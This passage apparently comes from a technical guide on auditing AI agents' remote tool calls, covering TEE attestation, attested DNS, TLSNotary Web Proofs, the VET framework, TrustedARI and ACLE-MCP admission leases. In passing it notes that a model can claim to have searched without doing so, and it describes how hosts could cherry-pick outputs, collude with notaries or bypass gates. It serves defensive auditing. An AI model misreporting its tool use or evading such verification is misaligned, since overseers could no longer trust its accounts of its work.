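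TrustMee includes checkers for SEV-SNP, TDX and SGX, and for two kinds of software evidence. Checking SEV-SNP evidence took 3.67 times as long as with Trustee's native code. Letting the checker use the host's cryptographic functions reduced this to 1.47 times, or less than 3 milliseconds extra. The TDX and SGX checkers were slightly faster than Trustee's own, but only because they used a different library. Native code using that library was about three times faster than the checkers. These delays hardly matter for a tool call. The more important concern is whose checkers to trust, which TrustMee leaves to the verifier's operator to decide.

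Transparent Attested DNS (aDNS) deals with another part of the problem, which is how a client learns what to expect from a server it has never used. DNS is the system that translates domain names into network addresses. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft's Azure Research, put a DNS server into a TEE and made it enforce a policy for each name:

1. The ticket server starts in its own TEE and obtains a report that covers its code, domain, address and public keys.
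2. The aDNS server checks the report against the policy for that domain, and records both in an append-only log.
3. It publishes the address, the report and the key as DNS records, and can obtain an ordinary web certificate for the key.
4. The gateway fetches the records, checks the report, and confirms that the TLS connection uses the same key.

Clients that don't check attestation also benefit, because another DNS record restricts certificate authorities to issuing certificates for the domain only when the aDNS server requests them. If an authority breaks this rule, public certificate logs can reveal it. Updates are also easier, since the ticket company changes one policy instead of every client, and the log keeps the old policy.

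The team tested aDNS with services on SGX and SEV-SNP. In a Firefox extension, checking a report took 27 milliseconds for SGX and 13 for SEV-SNP. The check ran during the 40-millisecond TLS handshake, so the whole connection took 41 milliseconds with or without it. The DNS server handled at most 1,350 queries a second, though ordinary DNS caches can absorb much of the load. The server ran on SGX, so clients that relied on its checks would be trusting Intel even for a service on AMD hardware. aDNS also enforces whatever policy the service's owner writes. If the ticket company's policy admits anything the company has signed, a dishonest release with its signature will pass.

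### What to keep for a later check

An auditor who arrives in October can't repeat a handshake from August. A saved certificate isn't enough on its own, because anyone who connects to the server receives it, so the retailer could file a genuine certificate with an invented call. The gateway's record, the certificate and the quote have to be kept together, along with the material needed to check them.

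| What to save | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| The gateway's signed record | The call, a hash of the reply, the time, and a hash of the server's public key |
| The server's certificate | The public key and the list of claims |
| The quote, usually inside the certificate | The measurement and the hash of the claims |
| The chip maker's certificates and revocation lists from that day | Whether the quote was acceptable at the time |
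| The reference value and its source | Which code the measurement represents |

The auditor follows the hashes from the record to the certificate, from the certificate to the quote, and from the quote to the code. The first step fails if the record doesn't contain a hash of the server's key. cMCP's documented fields don't include one, so the retailer would have to add it. The gateway would also have to run in a TEE, with the server check in its measured code, unless the server signs its replies with the attested key. Without either safeguard, the auditor has only the retailer's word that the call used the connection to that server.

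When a quote covers only one connection, the gateway also has to save the exporter, because nobody can recompute it later without the connection's secrets. With TLSLatch, saving the start of the handshake is enough, because the key share is sent unencrypted and anyone can hash it again.

The auditor can learn more by checking the quote twice, once with the chip maker's information from the day of the call and once with today's. The first check shows whether the gateway was right to accept the server. The second may show that the chip maker has since revoked a key or found a flaw in the firmware. The verification library that Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues wrote for aDNS can check evidence as of a past date. If the operator of an aDNS server publishes the server's log, the auditor can also find out, without asking the retailer, which TEEs had registered for the domain.

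### How far such servers are in use

CoBrowser's server looks more like a demonstration than a product. Ecosyste.ms dates the project to March 2025. Enterprise DNA, a directory of tools, later counted 22 stars on GitHub and seven copies by other developers, with no commit for 171 days. Another catalogue, Archestra's *attestable-mcp-server*, gave it 4 points out of 40 for its coverage of MCP. These figures don't measure how many people run the server, but the missing client suggests that few do.

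*Trust Is the Next Bottleneck* (2026), a talk at a confidential-computing conference in June, noted that MCP had no attestation layer and that no standard connected attestation across clouds. It also listed an "attestable-mcp-server" with signed clearances and tool lists. Those features match Metere's admission system, which doesn't measure code, so the listing isn't evidence that anyone has adopted CoBrowser's server. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026), a June draft at the IETF, was still setting out what combining attestation with TLS should achieve.

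Attested services such as Signal's already run at scale outside MCP. But Signal writes both the app and the server, so it can build the checks into both. An MCP gateway has to work with servers from companies it has never worked with, and those servers have no common way to present their evidence. For now, an auditor should expect most remote tool servers to offer no attestation evidence.

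## Check remote servers that offer no attestation

If the ticket company runs its service on ordinary machines, the auditor cannot learn what code handled the update to T-17. The same is true of most web services that agents use, and of tools such as web search that a model's developer runs inside its own service. In these cases, the auditor can at most obtain proof of origin, which shows that a particular service returned particular bytes in reply to a particular request. Only the server's side can supply proof of execution, which also shows which program produced the bytes.

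Proof of origin is still worth having, because without it the retailer could have typed "Ticket T-17 updated" itself.

### Why a saved connection convinces nobody else

A recording of the retailer's encrypted connection to the ticket company wouldn't help, because the retailer also holds the keys that protect the messages. Kalka and Kirejczyk (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol*, point out that a server doesn't have to sign the data it sends over TLS. Under AES-GCM, a common encryption method, the server turns each block of text *p* into

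*c* = *p* ⊕ Enc(*k*, counter)

where *k* is the shared key and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. With *k*, the retailer can encrypt a different reply in the same way and compute a matching authentication code.

### How a Web Proof works

A Web Proof prevents this by having a second party, the notary, keep part of the key from the retailer until the retailer has committed to the text of the exchange. The ticket company doesn't have to change anything, since the connection to its server looks like one from an ordinary TLS client. Remote MCP servers use HTTPS, so the method can cover MCP calls as well as calls to ordinary web services.

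In TLSNotary, the open-source protocol that Kalka and Kirejczyk describe, the update to T-17 would go like this:

1. **Joint handshake.** The ticket server has a secret number *s* and publishes *s*·*G*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. (Nobody knows a practical way to work back from *s*·*G* to *s*.) The retailer picks a secret *r* and the notary picks a secret *n*. They send the server the sum *r*·*G* + *n*·*G*, which looks like one client's public key.
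2. **Split key.** The server multiplies that sum by *s*. The retailer computes *r*·(*s*·*G*), the notary computes *n*·(*s*·*G*), and their two results add up to the server's:

   *s*·(*r*·*G* + *n*·*G*) = *r*·(*s*·*G*) + *n*·(*s*·*G*)

They use multi-party computation, a way to compute on inputs that stay secret, to derive shares of the encryption key without showing each other these results. Neither has the whole key.
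3. **Exchange.** The retailer and the notary jointly encrypt the request and decrypt the reply. Only the retailer sees the text.
4. **Commitment.** For each bit of the text, the notary has two random strings, one for 0 and one for 1. The retailer learns only the string that matches the real bit, and sends the notary a commitment based on a hash of the strings it learned.
5. **Signature.** After the connection closes, the notary reveals its key share so that the retailer can check that the notary followed the protocol. The retailer now has the whole key, but it has already committed to the text. The notary signs a header that contains this commitment and another to data that identifies the server.
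6. **Selective disclosure.** Months later, the retailer gives the auditor the signed header and the parts of the text it is willing to show. It can black out its API key.
7. **Verification.** The auditor checks the notary's signature, checks the disclosed text and the server's identity against the commitments, and reads the reply.

If the retailer changed "T-18" to "T-17" in step 6, some bits would flip. The retailer never learned the notary's strings for the flipped bits, so the hash would no longer match.

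The auditor should check what the retailer has blacked out, because the hidden text might show that a reply reading "status: resolved" belongs to another ticket, or include a warning that the change is awaiting approval. For T-17, the auditor needs to see at least the address and body of the request, the ticket number in the reply, and any error fields. It should also confirm that the domain belongs to the ticket company, because a retailer that controlled the domain could get a genuine Web Proof of replies it had written itself.

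TLSNotary also has practical limits. In February 2025 its FAQ still listed support for TLS 1.3, the current version, as planned, and the project's 2026 benchmark posts refer to alpha releases. A retailer should try the software on the services it uses before promising anyone evidence from it.

### Choosing the notary

The notary and the retailer together hold the whole key. If they collude, they can forge any reply, and the auditor would find nothing wrong with the proof because the notary's signature would be valid. Someone who stole the notary's signing key could also approve false proofs. Kalka and Kirejczyk write that the verifier must "absolutely trust" the notary.

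An older TLSNotary FAQ states that the protocol has no trust assumptions, but this is true only for a verifier who takes part in the session. TLSNotary's *public verifiability* (2026) states that the second party must be online during the session, and that anyone who fills that role themselves needs to trust nobody else. An auditor could do this during an evaluation with a fixed date. But nobody from the auditor's office was online when the support agent closed T-17, so the retailer needs a notary for that session.

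The retailer shouldn't run the notary. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) suggest a public service run by an independent organisation, a notary split among several parties, or one that runs in a TEE. In their tests, putting the notary in a TEE made a 32-message session 12% slower. They say that relying on a notary requires strictly less trust than relying on a TEE. That is fair for secrecy, since the notary never sees the text, but a dishonest notary can help to forge a proof just as a broken TEE can.

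Another option is to require signatures from several notaries, which TLSNotary recommends as protection against collusion. In the protocol above, the retailer works with one notary per connection, so getting a second signature would require sending the request again. This is harmless when the agent reads a ticket, but repeating a refund request would pay the customer twice.

TLSNotary also offers a *Proxy Mode*, in which the verifier or notary relays the encrypted traffic and can compare the retailer's later claims with it. This mode still depends on the same parties not colluding, and it adds a weak point on the network, because an attacker can fool the relay by diverting its connection to a server that impersonates the ticket company.

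### A proxy in a TEE

A TEE can replace the notary. The retailer sends its request in readable form to a program in the TEE. The program opens the TLS connection to the ticket company, forwards the request, and signs both it and the reply with a key that the hardware attestation covers. The retailer never has the session keys, so it can't rewrite the reply. The auditor checks the program's measurement and confirms that its code validates the ticket company's certificate. A gateway that already runs in a TEE could do this job if it also recorded each reply and the domain that sent it.

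| | Web Proof | TEE proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the readable text | The retailer, and later anyone it shows parts to | The retailer and the program in the TEE |
| Who could forge a proof | The retailer and the notary together | Someone who defeats the TEE or exploits a flaw in the program |
| Extra time for the first call (Grigor and colleagues) | 16% to 77% | 0% to 18% |
| Where the service sees the request come from | The retailer | The proxy |

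Grigor and colleagues recommend the proxy for public data such as prices. For calls that carry API keys or private prompts, they recommend Web Proofs, because the proxy handles secrets in readable form and attackers have sometimes read a TEE's memory even when they couldn't change what it does.

I would not apply this rule mechanically, because it depends on who hosts the proxy.

If the retailer runs the proxy, the secrets are its own and don't need to be hidden from the operator, but the retailer also controls the machine that the evidence depends on. If another company runs the proxy, the retailer would find it harder to forge evidence, but its API keys would pass through that company's hardware.

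### VET, from single calls to a whole agent

Grigor and colleagues propose VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), a framework that combines proofs of individual calls into a proof about an agent. It is meant to catch a host that swaps the model, alters inputs or invents outputs.

The framework starts from an agent identity document, which lists the model and every tool along with the way to check each one. An entry for the ticket service might look like this, with invented values:

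```
{"name": "update_ticket",
 "endpoint": "https://api.tickets.example/v2/tickets",
 "injection_algorithm_uid": "sha256:5c1e…",
 "parsing_algorithm_uid": "sha256:e07b…",
 "verification": {"TLSNotary": {
   "protocol_version": "v0.1.0-alpha.12",
   "notary_public_key": "…"}}}
```

The two algorithm hashes identify the function that turns a tool call into a web request and the function that turns the reply into text for the agent. The agent's identifier is a hash of the whole document, so it changes if a retailer switches to a friendlier notary.

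For each call, the verifier checks the Web Proof against the notary's key and the domain, then uses the two functions to confirm that the tool call produces the request and the reply produces the result. It also checks that the calls are consistent with each other. The model's API is a web service, so one Web Proof can show that the model called `update_ticket` on T-17. A second shows the request to the ticket company and the company's reply. The next request to the model repeats the conversation so far, so a third proof shows that the model received that reply. If all three match, the retailer changed neither the call nor the result on the way.

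Grigor and colleagues prove that the combination is sound if each part is, but only against

Adv<sub>agent</sub> = Adv<sub>model</sub> ∩ Adv<sub>tool 1</sub> ∩ Adv<sub>tool 2</sub> ∩ …

where each Adv is the set of attackers that one part's proof can withstand. An attacker has to be in every set for the guarantee to hold. An agent that uses Web Proofs for one tool and an Intel TEE for another therefore depends on both the notary and Intel.

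### Where the trust in the server went

In VET's formal model, a correct tool result satisfies *r* = tool(*x*), meaning that the tool really produces *r* from input *x*. A Web Proof shows only that the server returned *r* when it received *x*, so Grigor and colleagues assume that each outside component "behaves according to its specified interface". They also leave collusion between the host and such a component out of scope.

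This assumption is sensible for catching a dishonest host, but it doesn't help the auditor find out whether the ticket server is honest. A server that wrote nothing to its database and replied "Ticket T-17 updated" would pass every check in VET. Instead of trusting the retailer, the auditor has to trust the ticket company, the model's developer and the notary. Of the five links described earlier, Web Proofs can make the delivery of the call and the return of the result nearly certain, but confidence in the server's code stays at the illustrative 0.70.

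That helps if the ticket company has no reason to lie for the retailer. The auditor can also ask for read-only access to the retailer's account and look up T-17 directly. The lookup would show what the service now reports about the ticket, and would probably expose a server that had merely returned a false success message.

### What VET costs

The tests used short exchanges of 500 bytes out and 1 kilobyte back, with models from three hosts:

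| Model | Direct call | First call with a Web Proof | 32nd call with a Web Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 5.34 s (1.16×) | 8.86 s (1.93×) |
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 3.30 s (1.51×) | 7.30 s (3.35×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 2.46 s (1.37×) | 6.61 s (3.67×) |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.59 s (1.77×) | 6.03 s (6.70×) |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 1.33 s (1.77×) | 5.94 s (7.89×) |

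Grigor and colleagues say the overhead is typically under three times a direct call. That holds for every first call in the table, but by the 32nd call it holds only for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later calls take longer because the time for a Web Proof grows with the number of bytes, and each request to a model repeats the whole conversation. The comparison slightly overstates the overhead of later calls, because the baseline is a single short call and a direct call late in a long conversation would probably take longer too. Calls to a ticket server don't carry the conversation, so the first-call figures are a better guide for them.

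The team managed 32-call sessions only by opening a fresh connection for each message and preparing the next one while the current call was running. With one long connection, setup for six messages took 9.8 seconds instead of about 1.5, and six was the most it could handle. The public notary in the tests also limited each session to 4 kilobytes out and 16 back, while the team's own notaries allowed 64 each way. An update to T-17 fits easily within these limits, but many web pages don't.

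The team also built VeriTrade, a trading agent that publishes a proof with each decision. It fetches prices from CoinGecko and market sentiment from Polymarket through a TEE proxy, uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to decide what to do, and trades on the CoW Swap exchange. Calls to the model use Web Proofs because the API key and prompts are secret. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model calls also used a TEE proxy, but the difference hardly matters for an agent that trades every few hours.

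VeriTrade's proofs let anyone check that the model gave the published advice, but they don't show that it gave no other advice. A language model's output can vary from run to run, and the host decides which runs to publish. If the model recommended a certain purchase in 10% of runs, a host that asked 20 times would get that recommendation at least once with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that a host can select outputs this way and can also present old proofs as new.

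*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proves more about the agent's side. It runs the agent's program in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a mathematical proof that the program ran correctly on its inputs. The proof also covers checks of the server's certificate, the session keys and the reply's authentication code. Those checks alone wouldn't stop a host that holds the session keys from encrypting a reply of its own, so an auditor should ask who else witnessed the traffic. The proof covers how the agent processed the ticket server's reply, but not how the server produced it.

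### Requests that a routing service builds

Some agents reach models and tools through a routing service such as OpenRouter or Zapier. The router adds its own API key to the agent's request, rewrites the request for the provider and passes back the reply. A Web Proof of the agent's call covers only what the router returned. For example, Grigor and colleagues reached GPT-4o through a service called RedPill, so a proof of those calls is evidence of RedPill's reply, not OpenAI's.

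Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TrustedARI*, let the agent check the provider behind the router:

1. The agent and the router carry out the TLS handshake with the provider together, as if they were one client. The agent checks the provider's certificate itself, so the router can't quietly substitute a cheaper service.
2. They fill in an agreed template for the request. The agent supplies the ticket number, for instance, and the router supplies its API key. A joint computation assembles and encrypts the request without showing either side the other's fields, or even their lengths.
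3. The agent commits to its share of the key for replies, and the router then hands over its own share. Only the agent can read the reply.
4. The router still needs to know what to charge. The agent reports the usage figure and proves, without revealing the rest, that the figure comes from the encrypted reply.

The provider doesn't have to change anything. Setting up a connection took between 6.7 and 35.6 seconds, depending on the network, and about 134 megabytes of traffic, but later calls can reuse the connection. The paper's summary lists 0.19 seconds and 0.58 megabytes for building a request, but those figures cover only the assembly step that hides the lengths of the fields. With encryption included, an average request took 1.32 seconds of computation and 42.65 megabytes of traffic, almost 80,000 times the size of the request itself. The billing proof took 3.5 seconds, though the agent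 can produce it later.

TrustedARI protects the retailer from the router, and an outside auditor has no role in it. Li and colleagues assume that providers are honest and that the agent and router follow the protocol. After step 3 the retailer has the key for replies, so it could fabricate a reply for the auditor, much as it could with a saved connection. But the router has the encrypted reply and the retailer's commitment. If it kept both, the auditor could ask the retailer to prove the reply's contents, using the method that step 4 already applies to the usage figure. The router would then act as a notary, and the auditor would have to trust it not to collude with the retailer.

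### Tools that the model's developer runs

With a built-in tool such as web search, the retailer's application sends one request to the developer's API. The developer's machines run the model, execute its search calls and feed the results back to it, perhaps several times, before they return an answer, so no separate tool call passes through the retailer's gateway.

The answer might include a report of the search, such as this one with invented field names:

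```
{"type": "search_report",
 "query": "returns policy damaged goods",
 "results": [{"url": "https://shop.example/returns"}]}
```

A Web Proof of the answer shows that the developer's API returned this report. The notary took part in the connection between the retailer and the developer, but not in any connection between the developer and `shop.example`. The proof would be equally valid if the developer had used an old copy of the page, removed some results or run no search at all. The auditor can therefore conclude that the developer reported a search, but not that the search took place. The proof also protects the developer from a retailer that invents such a report.

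An entry that the developer's software adds when a tool runs is better evidence that the tool ran than a sentence in the model's answer, because a model can write "I checked the returns page" without having searched. The developer decides how much the API reports and may change this between versions. The retailer should save the complete reply, because the final text alone may not mention the tool.

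Some reports are easy to test. If a built-in tool ran code and the reply contains both the code and its output, the auditor can rerun the code. The auditor can also open the pages that a search cited, although they may have changed since.

For stronger evidence, the retailer can replace the agent's built-in search with a search tool called through its own gateway. A Web Proof or a TEE proxy can then cover the search company's reply. But the replacement may return different results, which may change how the agent behaves. An evaluation could then test a different system from the one customers use.

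Verification is harder when a developer tests its own agent on its own API, because the host and the outside component then belong to the same company. VET leaves this kind of collusion out of scope. The developer can make its API return any report it likes and obtain a genuine Web Proof of it. If an outside evaluator collects the proofs during the run, the developer can't change its account afterwards, but to learn what the tools actually did, the evaluator has to supply the tool servers itself or get attestation from the developer's machines.

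## Tie the proof to the individual call and to the services behind the server

When the retailer's gateway connects to an attested ticket server, the attestation shows what code the server has loaded at that moment. The call to update T-17 may come an hour later, and by then the ticket company could have replaced the program, gone back to an older version with a known flaw, or rerouted the traffic through another machine. The retailer's access token would still work, because OAuth permission doesn't depend on which code runs. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls this the post-authorization execution trust gap.

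If an attestation covers the connection's key, another machine can't take over the connection without that key. But this doesn't help if the same machine starts running different code. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of a server that loads its main code from an outside download service. After the retailer has approved the server, an attacker who breaks into the download service can swap that code. A launch measurement would cover the program that fetches the code, but not necessarily the code it fetches later.

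A server's data can also change while its code stays the same. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of TEEs for AI agents, warns that a protected machine can be rolled back to an older snapshot. If the ticket company's cloud provider restored a snapshot from before the agent closed T-17, the ticket would be open again, but the measurement would still match.

### Any copy of the server may answer

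Session-free MCP makes it harder to tie the proof to an individual call, because the copy of the server that answers may not be the one the gateway checked. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Deploying MCP 2026-07-28 Servers on AWS* describes such a server on Lambda, an Amazon service that starts copies of a program on demand.

The most direct solution is for each copy to sign its replies with its own attested key. Alternatively, a key service can give a shared signing key only to copies that pass attestation. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, recommend releasing keys on this condition. A signature from the shared key shows that an approved copy produced the reply, but not which one, and the auditor has to trust the key service's checks. The key service can't take back a key that a copy already holds in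 memory, so the keys should expire quickly. For credentials that identify a server to other services, Spina and colleagues suggest a lifetime of at most two or three times the interval between checks.

Retries cause a subtler problem, because the copy of the server that answers may not have done the work. In the Lambda design, the client attaches an identifier to an action, and the server stores its reply under a hash of that identifier. If the connection drops and the client repeats the request, the server returns the stored reply instead of acting again, which helps avoid paying a refund twice. But if copy A closed T-17 and copy B returned A's stored reply, an attestation from B would prove only that B looked up a reply. To prove that A closed T-17, the stored reply would have to include evidence from A.

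If copies of a server share connection secrets, an action can also run twice. TLS 1.3 lets a returning client send data before the handshake finishes. Spina and colleagues warn that an attacker can record this early data and send it to another copy, which may accept it. They say attested servers must turn the feature off, or reject early data and require a full handshake. They also note that a resumed connection relies on the attestation from the original one, which may be old by then.

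### The condition for admitting a call

Ding and colleagues want the server's side to check each sensitive call just before the tool runs. The retailer's host program first writes down what it is authorising, as a list *I*:

| Symbol | Meaning | Possible value for T-17 |
|---|---|---|
| *aud* | The server the call is for | The ticket server |
| *tool*, *op*, *obj* | The tool, the kind of operation and the object | `update_ticket`, write, T-17 |
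| *Θ* | Limits on the arguments | Status must be "resolved" |
| *D* | Approved downstream services | The ticket database |
| *B* | Limit on side effects | One change |
| *ρ* | Minimum standard for the server's state | An approved measurement, with debugging off |

A second list, *E*, describes what is about to happen on the server's side. It contains the call as it arrived, the identity *wid* of the workload that will handle it, that workload's state *s*, and the time *τ* of the evidence about that state. A workload is a running program together with its configuration. The condition is

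Allow(*E*) ⇒ OAuthOK ∧ FreshWorkload(*wid*, *s*, *τ*, *ρ*) ∧ WithinBounds(*E*, *I*)

A call may go ahead only if the access token is valid, the workload recently passed a check against the required standard, and the call stays within what the retailer authorised. Attestation when the connection opens can satisfy the second condition at that moment, but not an hour later. Meeting all three conditions doesn't guarantee that the tool works correctly or that the user wanted the call.

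### One call, from appraisal to receipt

For the update to T-17, ACLE-MCP would work like this:

1. **Risk.** The host program puts the call in a risk class. A low-risk read may go ahead with OAuth alone, if both companies' policies allow it. Uncertainty can move a call to a higher class but never to a lower one.
2. **Appraisal.** A verifier obtains evidence from the workload that should handle the call. It checks the nonce, the age of the evidence, the measurements and the ticket company's policy, then signs a result:

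   *AR* = Sign<sub>verifier</sub>(*wid*, state, time, expiry, policy version, verdict)

3. **Lease.** A lease issuer combines this result with the retailer's list *I* and the caller's public key. The lease is a permit for one bounded call to one workload, and it expires soon. It allows only what both companies' policies allow, and if the policies conflict, the issuer refuses.
4. **Gate.** The gateway sends the call with its access token, the lease and proof that it holds the matching private key. The Execution Gate, a program in front of the ticket server, checks all three. It also checks the age of the appraisal, whether someone has already used the lease, and whether the call fits the lease's limits.
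5. **Execution.** If every check passes, the gate hands the call to the ticket program.
6. **Receipt.** For high-impact calls, the lease can require a receipt that ties together the lease, the request, the appraisal, a hash of the result and a summary of the downstream services.

This kind of receipt would help an auditor more than a gateway record because it connects a particular request and result to an appraised server. The auditor would need to be able to trace the signing key to attested code. The auditor should also ask the verifier to keep the original hardware evidence, since the other parties normally receive only the verifier's signed result.

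In the published algorithm, the gate marks a single-use lease as used only after the tool has run, so two simultaneous requests with the same lease might both get through. An implementation should mark the lease as used before running the tool. The gate also checks the receipt after the tool has run, so a call that the gate reports as failed may already have changed the ticket.

The gate also has to identify the workload it is protecting. The algorithm compares the workload named in the appraisal with the one named in the lease, but because the lease was itself made from an appraisal, the names can match even when a different workload answers the call. For example, if a load balancer sits between the gate and ten copies of the server, an eleventh, unapproved copy could answer. Placing a gate beside each copy, or having the gate check the copy's key, would prevent this.

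### Who controls the gate

Ding and colleagues treat the ticket program as untrusted, but they trust the verifier, the lease issuer, the gate and the host program's description of the authorised call. The ticket company or its hosting platform controls the gate. The design therefore protects against an intruder who replaces the ticket program or an employee who deploys an old version by mistake. It gives much less protection against the ticket company itself, which could install a gate that approves everything.

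An auditor who doubts the ticket company should ask for the gate to run in a TEE, with its own measurement, and for an independent party to run the verifier and the lease issuer. These measures don't resolve doubts about the retailer, because the retailer's host program writes the list *I*. A valid lease therefore shows what the retailer asked for, not what its agent originally wrote.

The gate must also be the only way to reach the protected tool. If the ticket program accepts calls on an old web address or through an administrator's port, someone can skip every check. Ding and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't cover such routes. The ticket company could configure its program to accept connections only from the gate, and its database to accept changes only from approved copies. The retailer should treat a reply to a high-impact call as unproven if it comes without a valid receipt.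 Otherwise, an attacker who controls the routing could send the call to a substitute server and return "Ticket T-17 updated".

### What the experiments tested

The main comparison used four kinds of normal task, such as commenting on a GitHub issue, and six kinds of misuse. Ding and colleagues ran each of the ten scenarios ten times in each of five modes, for 500 observations. The last column below shows 95th-percentile latency, the time within which 95% of normal permitted calls finished.

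| Mode | What it checks | Misuse blocked | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth only | The access token | 0% | 12.20 ms |
| Attestation on connection | The token, and the server once | 0% | 17.30 ms |
| Capability only | A short-lived permit for a specified request | 66.7% | 11.57 ms |
| Stateful policy | The tool, arguments, order of calls and declared downstream services | 83.3% | 11.06 ms |
| Full ACLE-MCP | All the checks described above | 100% | 15.34 ms |

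Every mode allowed all the normal tasks, so the full design didn't succeed simply by refusing everything.

The 0% makes attestation on connection look worse than it is, because none of the six kinds of misuse directly tests a replaced server, the problem that motivated the design. The six were calling the wrong tool, running a call before validating it, inserting an extra step, reusing permission from another step, downgrading or repeating a call, and changing a request's meaning while it streams. Checking the server's code on connection isn't meant to stop an agent from calling the wrong tool.

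The percentages also come from very few distinct cases. Each mode blocked a given kind of misuse either every time or never, so 83.3% means five kinds out of six, and the ten repetitions add little. Ding and colleagues wrote all the attacks themselves. The extra 3.14 milliseconds (25.7%) over OAuth alone is a rough figure, based on 40 calls in each of the two modes. Attestation on connection was slower than the full design even though it does less per call, which suggests that the test setup affected these small differences.

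A second experiment did include replaced servers and old appraisals. It removed one part of the design at a time and ran 190 attacks that the full version should block:

| Removed | Attacks blocked, out of 190 | What got through |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 190 | None |
| Proof of the sender | 170 | Replayed tokens and leases passed to another client |
| Freshness checks | 170 | Servers changed after appraisal, and reused appraisals |
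| Attestation and the link to the workload | 160 | Compromised, replaced or mismatched workloads |
| Downstream limits | 160 | Undeclared proxies, and requests to internal cloud services |
| Receipt checks | 150 | Missing, forged or mismatched receipts |

These results show that each check serves a separate purpose, but not which check matters most, because the totals depend on how many attacks of each kind Ding and colleagues wrote. They ran 19 attack scenarios ten times each. Removing the receipt checks caused the largest drop because four of the 19 scenarios targeted receipts. The experiment also handled one request at a time, so it couldn't have exposed the problem with simultaneous use of a lease.

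The main tests simulated the OAuth login, the appraisal and the proof of the sender. A separate test used real login software and a standard MCP server, and an optional part checked quotes from a software TPM. Those quotes didn't cover every property of the ticket program that a lease might depend on. These tests show that the parts can work together, but not yet how the design would perform on attested hardware or against an independent attacker.

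### How old an appraisal can be

The gate accepts an appraisal only if its age is within a chosen window Δ:

*t*<sub>call</sub> − *τ* ≤ Δ

If someone replaces the server after time *τ* and the call arrives before the window closes, the gate still accepts the old result. Ding and colleagues tested such attacks with different window lengths. A 50-millisecond window blocked all of them, a 500-millisecond window blocked 60%, and a 5,000-millisecond window blocked none.

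These cut-offs depend on how long the simulated attacks waited between the appraisal and the call. A faster attacker could also succeed within 50 milliseconds. More generally, an attestation made at the start of a long connection does not protect against a later replacement unless something else links the call to the attested program. cMCP's 24-hour default would therefore be far too long for this purpose, though it applies to the gateway's attestation and not the ticket server's.

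Short windows may be hard to achieve on real hardware. In the Proof-of-Guardrail tests, producing an attestation took about 100 milliseconds, so every call might miss a 50-millisecond window if the clock starts when the verifier asks for evidence. Reusing saved appraisals cut calls to the verifier from 210 to 27 in the ablation tests, but reduced latency by only about 7%.

A signed reply can make the appraisal's age matter less. A replacement program can't sign with a key that never leaves the TEE, so the auditor can connect the reply to the measured program even if the attestation is a day old. The signature doesn't rule out code that the program loads later or an attacker who takes control of it while it runs, so those risks still call for recent evidence.

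Ding and colleagues also suggest cancelling leases when a workload changes, or making each lease single-use. Cancellation works only if something detects the change in time. A single-use lease limits the damage to one call, but that could be the call that issues the refund.

### Servers that pass the call on

The attested ticket server may not do the work itself. Many tool servers are connectors, which translate an MCP call into a request to another service. Suppose the ticket company's server receives `update_ticket`, sends a web request to `api.desk.example`, and turns the response into "Ticket T-17 updated". The attestation covers the connector but not the program that changes the ticket, which belongs to another company and may run on ordinary machines.

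The attestation can still provide proof of origin for the answer if the connector records the exchange and signs it inside the TEE, as the TEE proxy described earlier does. But `api.desk.example` could return "done" without changing anything.

In the earlier illustrative calculation, better evidence raised the auditor's confidence in the server's code from 0.70 to 0.95. If 0.95 applies only to the connector and confidence in the service behind it is 0.70, the chance that both are sound is between 0.65 and 0.70. Most of the remaining doubt is about the service, which the attestation doesn't cover.

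| What lies behind the attested server | What the auditor can get | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A database in the same TEE | One measurement that covers both programs | Whether someone restored old data |
| A database in its own TEE | A second attestation, which the ticket server checks | The same, and whether the server wrote to that database |
| Another company's ordinary service | A signed copy of the request and answer | What that service did |
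| A service that nobody declared | Perhaps a record of an unexpected connection | Everything else about it |

### Declared services and controlled traffic

ACLE-MCP's set *D* lists the downstream services that a call may use. The weakest way to apply it is to compare *D* with the ticket company's own description of its dependencies, which may leave some out. A better way is to force all outgoing traffic through a component that enforces the list. The auditor then needs evidence about that component and its rules as well as the ticket program.

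Spina and colleagues describe a monitor that runs in the operating system's kernel on the protected machine. It compares each attempted connection with a list and can block those that aren't on it. The ticket company's network administrators can't override these rules by changing the network outside the machine. However, the monitor normally checks only the destination of the traffic, not its content, so it can miss data hidden in a permitted connection, as in the tests by Aun and colleagues, where salary records left through an approved host.

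A list of destinations also covers only the first hop. If `api.desk.example` is on the list, the ticket server can send it data, which it can then forward anywhere. Ding and colleagues exclude hidden dependencies that nobody declares and no component monitors. An auditor should therefore describe the result as "the ticket server contacted only these addresses", not "only these services handled the data".

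### Proofs for each hop

To cover a longer chain, each service has to provide evidence about its own part. Ding and colleagues require a separate lease for each protected hop unless the first lease already includes the next service. Receipts could form a matching chain. For example, service *i* could sign

*R*<sub>i</sub> = Sign<sub>i</sub>(*H*(request<sub>i</sub>), *H*(reply<sub>i</sub>), *H*(*R*<sub>i+1</sub>))

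where *R*<sub>i+1</sub> is the receipt from the service it called, and an attestation covers each signing key. The auditor starts with the ticket server's receipt, finds the next one by its hash, and continues until a service has none. From there on, the auditor is back to trusting a company's word. A service could also call another and leave its receipt out, so the chain needs controlled traffic too.

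The auditor also needs to know which services belong in the chain. Large applications often consist of many small programs called microservices. *Fortify Your Foundations* (2024) notes that the MarbleRun framework can prove that all of them are attested, but the verifier has to know how they fit together to check the proof. Companies often won't disclose this because it may help competitors. A reviewer under a confidentiality agreement could examine the structure and sign a statement about it, as with private source code.

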